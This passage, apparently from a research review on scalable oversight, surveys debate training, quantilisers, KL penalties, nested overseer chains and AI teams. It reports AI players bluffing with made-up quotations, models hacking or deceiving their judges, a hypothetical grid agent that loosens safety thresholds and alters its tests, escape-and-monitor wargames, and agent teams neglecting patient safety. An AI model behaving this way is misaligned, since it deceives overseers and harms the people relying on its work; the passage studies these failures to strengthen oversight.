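Speaking last gave the critic an advantage, as in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

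This happened even though the judge was instructed in its prompt to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to in its own prompt.

The limit reduces how much the critic can gain from bad arguments, but the critic still has an incentive to make them. Trained critics argued over ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, which sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held up. Overall accuracy was similar under all three limits, so the exact number does not seem to matter much between 50 and 150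 words. The method stops working somewhere above 150 words, and a designer would have to find that point again for a new judge or task.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. They compared the baseline, the usual two-turn debate, and a three-turn debate in which the proposer could reply to the critique under the same kind of word limit.

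The judge stayed most reliable in three-turn debate, followed by two-turn debate and then the baseline, and accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as the one from two-turn debate with the ordinary judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggested that the rate of decline may matter more than the level.

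In two-turn debates before the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge usually believed it. The rebuttal let the proposer answer the critic. In one example, the critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative but named no error in it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and explained its role in the argument, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

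In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge, probably because it already resisted most bluffs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reported no benefit from rebuttals in debates without training. Its critic could agree with the proposer and was not rewarded for winning, so it probably gave the proposer less to rebut. An extra turn therefore seems to help mainly when the judge would otherwise accept false accusations.

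### Players told to mislead

In a further test, the players were prompted to work against the truth. The proposer was supposed to solve the problem in private, plant one subtle mistake that changed the answer, and hide the mistake from the judge. Early in training, it was bad at this and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Training then removed the behaviour. The proposer began far less accurate than usual but reached a similar peak accuracy, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This happened with and without a critic, so the reward was the main reason training overcame the prompt. As before, adding a critic raised peak accuracy and made the judge more reliable.

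Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model can easily ignore a prompt once training rewards ignoring it, but it might keep a harmful aim it had acquired through earlier training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues instructed debaters to answer badly on one topic and found that training restored accuracy on that topic more slowly when debates were longer.

### Changes that failed

Several other changes did no better than the baseline, or did worse. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the one it judged better, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. This was meant to make a wrong solution easier to spot beside a correct one, but the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster. This is probably because the judge must pick a winner even when both solutions are correct or both are wrong. In those cases, the reward can only reflect style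 or other features unrelated to correctness. If 70% of solutions are correct and the two are independent, this happens 58% of the time. The share is higher in practice, because easy problems tend to produce two correct solutions and hard problems two wrong ones.

Another variant made the proposer write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Limits on speech therefore don't always help. The successful limit restricted the critic, whereas this one restricted the proposer, whose answers the developer wants.

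In preliminary runs, allowing draws also gave results similar to or worse than the baseline's. Fixed critics did too, and from this Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

### What a short critique leaves out

The main drawback of the limit is that a critic may not have room to explain a subtle flaw. This seems a minor problem for competition problems. The error about the lower bound fitted into 70 words, and so would the error in the letters problem, because each solution failed at a single identifiable step.

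Longer work makes the problem harder. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say that an AI agent's attempt at one task can run to millions of tokens. Pointing to a position in a record of a million tokens takes only about 20 bits, so a critic can always say where to look, even in a short critique. In the theorems about debate, the location is nearly enough, because the judge can recognise an error once the debate reaches it. A real judge might also need to know what the agent was trying to do, what it had read earlier and why an ordinary-looking command was harmful. Explaining this could easily take more than 150 words.

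The scoring rule also makes the critic's task harder. The judge decides whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. Even after the critic finds a flawed step, the judge may therefore have to solve the problem independently to know who should win. This removes part of debate's intended advantage, that checking one disputed step should be easier than finding the answer.

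Another experiment suggests that the word limit is not the only difficulty. The researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained critics on the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do it well, so the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones. A critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or it may have changed its initial judgment too rarely. A critic rewarded for correct verdicts gains nothing by misleading anyone, so varying its word limit would show how much of the problem comes from brevity.

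Kenton and colleagues consider finding less restrictive ways to balance the game an essential next step. Their suggestions include new protocols, extra rules in the judge's prompt, and judges strong enough to handle longer arguments.

### Does the critic's honesty matter?

The researchers plan to use only the proposer's first answer once training is over. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic that lies is doing its job as long as the pressure makes the proposer's answers more accurate. A critic's advantage can even be useful, because the proposer must then write a solution convincing enough to withstand unfair attacks.

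The transcripts fell short of this ideal. Critics pointed out real mistakes, but they also wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution for what they called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Kenton and colleagues concede that this "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

The runs without a limit are the better reason for concern. They show that a critic's dishonesty can ruin the proposer, so a developer cannot ignore it merely because the critic has no role after training. In this study, the answer key allowed the researchers to confirm that the word limit had prevented such a collapse. For tasks without an answer key, they propose using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute. (Whether more accurate answers also indicate a better-aligned model is a separate question.)

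### Why a fixed judge needs help

The blog post proposes a broader hypothesis, that strong optimisation will find and exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. The evidence is that every proposer the study trained alone against a judge learned to hack the judge, though those runs covered one family of models and one kind of task.

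*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern more starkly in a different kind of system, a language model trained against a second network that estimated its chance of success. When the estimator was frozen, its scores rose from about 3 to over 80 while the language model's true success rate on the same problems fell from 78% to zero. Training the estimator more before freezing it did not help, but refitting it after every update to the language model kept its scores realistic.

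A better judge can still limit the damage. Wang (2026) found this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using much smaller models and no debate. Wang trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems against various frozen judges. Average accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the twelve pairings, although the judges accepted more and more answers. An answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points but gave the smaller one no clear gain. Against a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100%. Against a judge with 7 billion, its accuracy stayed at 33% and the acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%.

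Wang also questions Kenton and colleagues' claim that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If the gap in ability were the deciding factor, a judge with a larger lead over the model should resist hacking for longer. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was hacked 3.5 times sooner. Across all the pairings, a judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly it was eventually fooled better than the gap did. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, so the results provide little evidence about the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues. Still, the results suggest choosing a judge for its measured ability to spot wrong answers and not simply for its size relative to the proposer.

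Another option is to let the judge learn. *J-Zero* (2026) updates its judge during training with pairs of answers. Some are below the current model's level, and others are built from subtasks to exceed what the model can do in one attempt. J-Zero outperformed a version with a fixed judge and was still improving after ten rounds, whereas two earlier self-play methods peaked after two rounds. The pairs built from subtasks, which resemble small-scale amplification, contributed more than the others. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than such updating as models grow more capable, because the critic's ability grows with the proposer's.

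But the judge in their debates is also a fixed source of reward, and the critic trains against it too. If the hypothesis is right, debate protects the judge from the proposer but exposes it to the critic, as happened in the runs without a word limit. The limit reduces that exposure but doesn't fix the judge's weaknesses, so a more capable critic, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit them in under 150 words.

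## Limiting how hard the players optimise

A word limit restricts what a player can say, but the player still looks for the most persuasive text that fits. Designers can also limit the search, so that it stops short of whatever the judge would score highest. This helps if the outputs that fool the judge are rare and only a thorough search would find them, but the best honest outputs may also be rare, and a limited search could miss them.

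### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's summary of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it behaves more like a maximiser.

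Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and Q(*a*) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and scales up the rest until the probabilities add to one again, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely:

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*

Now let c(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

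expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the base distribution

If one action in 10,000 under the base distribution is a disaster and *q* is 0.01, the chance of a disaster is at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1%. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous or why their scores are too high. No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Any such method must keep the probability of each action *a* at or below D(*a*)/*q*, and the expected score is highest when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as that limit allows.

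The same inequality also limits how often a quantiliser succeeds. If one action in a million is a brilliant solution, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 will find it, on average, at most once in 10,000 tries.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilisation's guarantee is useful when the score may badly overrate an action but cannot underrate one by much. If the score mostly underrates actions, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better guarantee. If errors in both directions can be unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. In a debate, quantilising the proposer therefore protects against a judge that accepts false answers, but offers less protection when a critic has persuaded the judge to reject correct ones.

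Carey also tested quantilisers that learned from recordings of human play in three simple computer tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel. Agents trained only to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better than these agents on the real aim. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation of the human players in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

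### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple, and asks where a designer would find a heap that good. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but *my personal research agenda version 1*, a forum post in favour of quantilisers, points out that the top 1% of people on a coding task might have got there by cheating. Designers may also be tempted to keep lowering *q*, because each reduction seems to improve performance, but the risk rises each time until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

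The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that makes two decisions with *q* = 1/8 for each can make a particular pair of actions 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely as the base distribution would. In one thought experiment, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and each choice has a 50% chance under the base distribution. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the trader could write any program that fits into a million bits. Quantilising the whole sequence would restore the bound, but the agent would then have to rank whole sequences.

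Language models face this problem because they write one token at a time. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely. That is enough to remove any guarantee about an event that happened once in 10,000 answers before training. The research agenda therefore argues that today's models have lost most of a quantiliser's protection.

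### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

The usual limit in language-model training is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For each output of the new model, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the output has become, then average over the new model's outputs. Training maximises

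average score − (1/β) × KL divergence

where β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β means a weaker penalty. As Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, explain, the exact solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(β × score) and then rescales the total to one.

Suppose that one output in 10,000 is a disaster and that the judge scores disasters one point above everything else. The formula then gives these results:

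| β | Share of outputs that are disasters |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 12 | 94% |

The judge errs on one in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs, so a developer who checked it on those outputs would find almost no errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of the pattern in the table, that the effect of a faulty score grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

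If scores always lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution never makes an output more than e^β times as likely. A β of 4.6 then gives the same protection as a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01. The debates run by Kenton and colleagues use a score of this kind, the share of a judge's votes, as the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also attributes more stable training to keeping the reward between 0 and 1.

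Without such a bound, the penalty can fail completely, because it limits only an average. Suppose the starting model would produce a certain output once in a trillion tries, and the new model produces it once in a thousand. The output has become a billion times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. If the judge gives that output a score of a million, the average score rises by 1,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes this failure, known as catastrophic Goodhart, which can occur whenever extreme scores are common enough. The paper's remedy is to measure distance with the Rényi divergence instead, which limits how far the highest-scoring outliers can dominate.

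Experiments with the KL penalty have given mixed results. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained against an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty, but a reward model trained to give cautious scores made it unnecessary. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general instructions against judges that gave scores without reasoning first. All the models learned to exploit their judge by the end of training. Larger judges delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. A strong enough penalty would have kept the models close to where they started, but they would have learned little.

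A designer can't judge the safety of a training run only from how far the model has moved, because the route it took may matter too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested a method that periodically resets the penalty's reference point to the current model. In theory, *k* resets should give the same result as dividing the penalty's weight by *k*. The reward model's scores looked similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

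### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping limits the number of training steps, but someone has to choose when to stop. Stopping only when the judge's scores level off can be too late. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that quality may begin to fall while the scores are still rising, as happened with the proposers that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic. A sound stopping rule needs evidence about quality that the training process cannot influence.

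A stronger judge, kept out of training, could provide such evidence, and Kenton and colleagues proposed one for tasks without an answer key, but Liu, Yu and colleagues show that such a judge can be fooled. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. In one part of the study, they trained smaller judges to imitate its reasoning, then trained other models against the smaller judges. The large model's scores for these other models kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of the models, they found it consistently used text that deceived the judge instead of doing the task. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

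Human experts are harder to replace but can check only a few outputs, so the choice of outputs matters. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a judge that overrates many rare kinds of bad output. If 100 such kinds together make up one in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs, their theorem implies that experts could label 700,000 of those outputs and would probably still miss at least a dozen kinds. With enough optimisation pressure, the missed kinds would come to dominate the model's outputs. About 1,500 labels would probably be enough if the labelled outputs came from a distribution designed to cover wherever training might lead the model.

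To sample from this distribution, the developer trains a model against the uncorrected judge and then draws from that model, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. In experiments on clinical note writing and sycophancy, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with the starting model's outputs did not. The theory assumes that the judge is never too far from the truth, which a developer usually cannot verify.

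Limiting how hard the players optimise has a drawback even with a perfect stopping rule. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents whose fixed reward depends only on outcomes. In their example, an agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. A weak agent can do little damage, but a very capable one might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

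They prove that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains a vast amount of information about what people want. The reward has to rank a huge number of safe outcomes correctly, because any particular one may turn out to be unattainable. (The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, though an extension allows for groups of similar outcomes.)

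They also prove that, however little information the reward can contain, some combination of reward and KL penalty strength does better than acting without any information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem shows that a good setting exists, but not how to find it.

### Turning the limit into an explicit constraint

With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses the price of drifting and finds out later how far the model went. Constrained optimisation works the other way round. The designer chooses the limit, and the training algorithm adjusts the price. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard Lagrangian method. If a model must average at least 0.9 on a safety measure, for example, its reward becomes

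judge's score + λ × safety score

The algorithm raises λ while the average safety score is below 0.9 and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, while the average is above 0.9. The model therefore gains nothing by raising the score far above 0.9.

However, λ makes the safety measure part of the reward, so a model under pressure to reach 0.9 may learn to exploit that measure too. In an online discussion of amplification, one participant suggested addressing this issue by requiring a model to be transparent to its overseer instead of rewarding it for transparency, so that it would have less reason to fake transparency. But the participant doubted that this would work, because transparency may be too hard to achieve without a direct reward, and a model with aims of its own might fake it anyway.

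*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a hard rule sometimes removes an exploit more directly than a penalty does. For instance, a filter could reject any solution that contains text impersonating the judge. However, the designer has to know about an exploit before banning it, whereas a limit on the search also covers unknown exploits.

### An image game with adjustable players

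An experiment from August 2026 measured how debate and consultancy change as the players search harder. The task was to classify an image, such as a handwritten digit, into one of ten classes. The judge, a small neural network, saw only four of the image's 36 grid cells, while the players saw the whole image.

In consultancy, one agent names a class and shows the four cells that best support it. In debate, the proposer names a class and the two players then choose cells, either two each or one at a time in turn. The critic picks cells that lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's class. A program, rather than a trained model, chooses each player's moves by searching every possible continuation for the best move against the judge, so poor training cannot explain any result.

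Each player then becomes a quantiliser, a weaker player that ranks its possible moves and picks one at random from the best *k*. With *k* = 1 it plays perfectly, and with the largest *k* it chooses cells at random. The agent still chooses the class exactly, because a random class would usually be wrong. At the weakest setting, it names the class that the judge finds most likely on average over all 58,905 sets of four cells, which is like asking the judge the same question thousands of times with different evidence.

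The experiments used three image datasets, each in its original form and in a "whitened" form that removes the simplest statistical differences between classes. In the first tests, the judge was trained on random cells and then frozen. The table shows how often the agent named the right class.

| Images | Random cells | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters (four turns) | Classifier that sees the whole image |
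|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Colour photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Colour photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the consultant grew stronger, its accuracy fell almost steadily, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, because it found unusual sets of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong class. Debate stayed close to its starting accuracy because the critic could spoil these selections. But even at its best setting, debate with equally strong players beat random cells by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six collections. The critic therefore mainly limited the search, stopping the proposer from misleading the judge but adding little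 evidence that the judge could use. Weakening the consultant achieved nearly the same result without a critic.

Random cells are unusually good evidence, however, because most patches of a digit help identify it. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a particular question about it. In a task like the book one, a designer who weakened the search would lose the useful evidence along with the misleading evidence.

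The experiment also shows that the strength is hard to choose, because the best setting depends on what the developer measures. A developer could measure how often the consultant's own class is right, or how often the judge picks the right class from the cells it sees. The consultant's own answers were most accurate at or near the weakest setting. The judge's answers improved as the consultant chose more informative cells, then got worse as it began to mislead. On five of the six collections, the judge's accuracy peaked 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. A developer who tuned the limit by the judge's accuracy would allow far more optimisation than is good for the consultant's own answers.

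### When the judge learns, and when the critic commits

The researchers then let the judge learn from the games. At each step the players searched a sample of 1,296 plays per image for their best moves against the current judge, and the judge updated towards the true class. This way, the judge could learn that the players had chosen the cells to persuade it.

They compared three scoring rules:

- Under the asymmetric rule, the critic names no class and only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's. Criticism costs the critic nothing, which can make the judge too doubtful of correct answers.
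- Under the symmetric rule, the critic also names a class before any cells appear. The proposer's payoff is the judge's probability for its own class minus the probability for the critic's.
- Under the last-commitment rule, the payoff is the same, but the critic names its class only after all four cells are visible.

A serious fault of the symmetric rule is that it can leave both players with no reason to choose informative cells. If the proposer names the right class, the critic's best choice is often to name the same one, and the payoff is then zero whatever the cells show. When the judge could see only the cells, it classified about 58% of digits correctly under this rule, slightly fewer than with random cells. The proposers still named the right class 88% to 94% of the time.

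Having the critic commit last removes this fault. Suppose the proposer says "7". If the visible cells lead the judge to give "1" 60% and "7" 30%, the critic names "1" and the proposer's payoff is −0.3. If they lead the judge to favour "7", the critic's best choice is also "7", and the payoff is zero. The proposer therefore has to show cells that put its class ahead, while the critic looks for cells that favour another. The judge's accuracy on digits rose to 88% with two turns and 81% with four. The asymmetric rule was more accurate, at 92% and 85%, so the case for having the critic commit last is that it must defend an alternative while the incentive to show good evidence remains.

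A designer could instead forbid the players from giving the same answer. That works when the answer is one of ten digits, but for an open question nobody has a reliable way to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

In a more realistic version, where the judge could also see which class the proposer had named, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy. On digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and two-turn debate with the last-commitment rule reached 94.1%. On whitened clothing images, both reached 75.5%. Four-turn debates did worse, and the researchers could not explain why. The judge had learned to accept the proposer's claim in nearly every case, while still penalising false claims often enough to keep most proposers honest.

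This weakens the case that debate succeeds for the reason given in the complexity theorems. Those theorems assume a judge whose only weakness is limited computing power. Training brought the judge closer to that ideal, and having a critic no longer helped. But the judge was a very small network, and the players could not explain their evidence in words. Letting them attach a single yes-or-no signal to each cell made almost no difference. Debate might still help when a judge has all the evidence but needs someone else's reasoning to understand it.

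Training the judge also required the true class of every image, and such labels are usually unavailable in scalable oversight. The results with a frozen judge are more relevant to settings without them, and in those results it helped to limit how hard the players optimised.

### Whether a competitive system can search less

Paul Christiano thought quantilisers and KL penalties might help but could not replace a secure evaluator. Searching many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is very effective, and a system that never did this would lose to systems that did. Amplification also searches for good answers inside the tree, so he preferred to remove the evaluator's flaws, mainly through security amplification.

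Another participant replied that the two kinds of search carry different risks. An overseer who decides to search knows the situation and can choose how many candidates to consider and which kinds to avoid generating because they are most likely to trigger a flaw, whereas a training algorithm applies the limits its designer set beforehand to every situation. On this view, it makes sense to limit optimisation during training even if the finished system will search in other ways.

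How much performance this limit sacrifices depends on what the system is for. *my personal research agenda version 1* argues that a system performing like the top 10% to 20% of well-meaning people, but faster and in many copies, would be enough to speed up alignment research. This argument assumes that developers cooperate instead of racing, an assumption Christiano rejects in his objection. It also works only for problems that capable people solve fairly often. Finding an idea that one attempt in a million would produce requires *q* to be close to one in a million, and at that setting the bound gives no guarantee against disasters with a base rate of one in 10,000. For such discoveries, Christiano's conclusion seems right, and the evaluation itself has to withstand a strong search.

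### Agents that aim to please a grader

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker made a more basic objection in 2022. They argued against building any agent whose goal is a high mark from a grader, because such an agent has a reason to look for inputs that fool the grader.

Turner and Baker compare two children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares only about doing what his mother would rate as working hard. At first both behave well. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates time near the gym more highly. The second child starts to spend time there, and as he gets cleverer he finds stranger and more effective ways to raise his rating. Turner and Baker think it doesn't help to make the mother cleverer at the same pace, because judging a plan is no longer easier than making one when the planner knows how the judge works and is trying to deceive it. They are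 also not satisfied with quantilisers, and ask what the base distribution and the threshold would be, and whether any threshold would select mostly good plans.

The objection concerns what a trained agent wants. A model rewarded by a judge might come to care about solving the problem, like the first child, or about the judge's verdict, like the second. Turner and Baker state that they aren't criticising the use of a grader in training, and they accept using one to produce the first kind of agent.

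Limits on optimisation may therefore help in a way that the quantiliser bound does not capture. If a model learns to solve problems before it discovers that it can fool the judge, stopping training in between avoids rewarding the deception. The gap may be short, because the proposers that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic began impersonating the judge early in the run. This doesn't show that the models were deliberately trying to please the judge, since a habit that happens to earn reward can look the same.

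## Limits on chains of overseers and teams of agents

Word limits and quantilisers restrict one player in one game. When one AI passes oversight or work to another, a designer also has to decide how many hand-overs to allow, what authority each one carries, and who is responsible for the overall result. Rewarding success doesn't settle these questions. Earlier disputes about whether a system made of aligned parts is itself aligned were mostly theoretical, but since 2025 researchers have begun to measure what happens in chains of overseers and teams of agents.

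### Overseers that supervise stronger systems

In nested oversight, a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger AI is then trusted to supervise a still stronger one, and so on up to the system that people want to control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

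p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in one game differs from its general ability, for which the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They link the two with a line that has three parts. Models below some level of ability can't play the game, so the line starts flat. It then rises steadily, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. After checking this shape on a simple counting game with a known best strategy, they applied it to four games:

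- In Mafia, five villagers (the overseers) try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters, who argue assigned sides, are its opponents.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a malfunction in a working program and the overseer inspects the code.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the outcome.

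The table shows how skill at each game changed with general ability. The last column gives the estimated chance of overseeing a target 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with the best number of levels.

| Game | Overseer's skill | Opponent's skill | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
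| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but 51.7% is a weak result because a judge who guesses is right half the time in a single debate. All four figures also depend on extending the lines beyond the data. The 14 models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, short of the 400 assumed here.

### Choosing the number of levels

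An extra level makes every step smaller, but it also adds a step that can fail. Let *G* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final target, and *D* the amount by which the target's rating in the game exceeds the first overseer's. If game skill rises one point for every point of general ability on both sides, a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

[1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]⁻ⁿ

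One of the paper's examples has *G* = 500 and *D* = 300. The formula then gives these results:

| Levels | Ability gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | 61% | 14% |
| 5 | 100 | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | 50 | 70% | 3% |

In this example, the best chain has two levels, and it still fails more than 80% of the time. An overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, so it wins 76% of the time. Making the steps smaller cannot raise the success rate of any step above 76%, so a long chain will almost certainly fail at some step.

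The choice of game matters far more than the number of levels. If *D* were −500 instead of 300, a single level would succeed 95% of the time, and the best chain, which has three levels, would succeed 98% of the time. In a game where the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, adding levels doesn't help. A designer therefore needs a form of oversight that favours the overseer before deciding how many levels to use.

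The calculation multiplies the chances of success at each level, which assumes that the levels succeed or fail independently. Without that assumption, if two levels each work 43% of the time, the chance that both work could be anywhere from 0% to 43%. The model also treats an AI as trustworthy once its overseer has won. A real AI might pass its own check and later be lenient toward the AI it supervises.

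One remedy is to put several overseers at each level. If any one of three independent overseers could catch the opponent, the chance of success at each step of the two-level chain would rise from 43% to 81%, and the whole chain would succeed 66% of the time, ignoring false alarms. Three overseers that always made the same mistakes would leave the chance at each step at 43%. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that overseers built on the same models as the agents they monitor can inherit the same biases and fail together, and it recommends varied sources of evidence and separate authority for different overseers.

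Collusion would be worse than shared mistakes. Engels and colleagues leave collusion out of their debate model, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that coordinated across separate test runs.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In nested oversight, each overseer has the job of checking the next system, but when a team of agents divides up a task, there may be no agent assigned to check the others. Shen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that models with alignment training can still act in misaligned ways as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tested remedies.

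The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the task shows which goal is given up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 per person and each of the other patients cost $500, so the average was at least $1,445.

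The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the program into eight modules, and the coders could not message one another. The researchers ran a typical set-up about 30 times with each of five models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than 5 for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

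Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to one another. Coders kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real patient records, so they often did not find out how many cases it missed. When a coder did find out, it was less likely than a single agent to try to fix the program.

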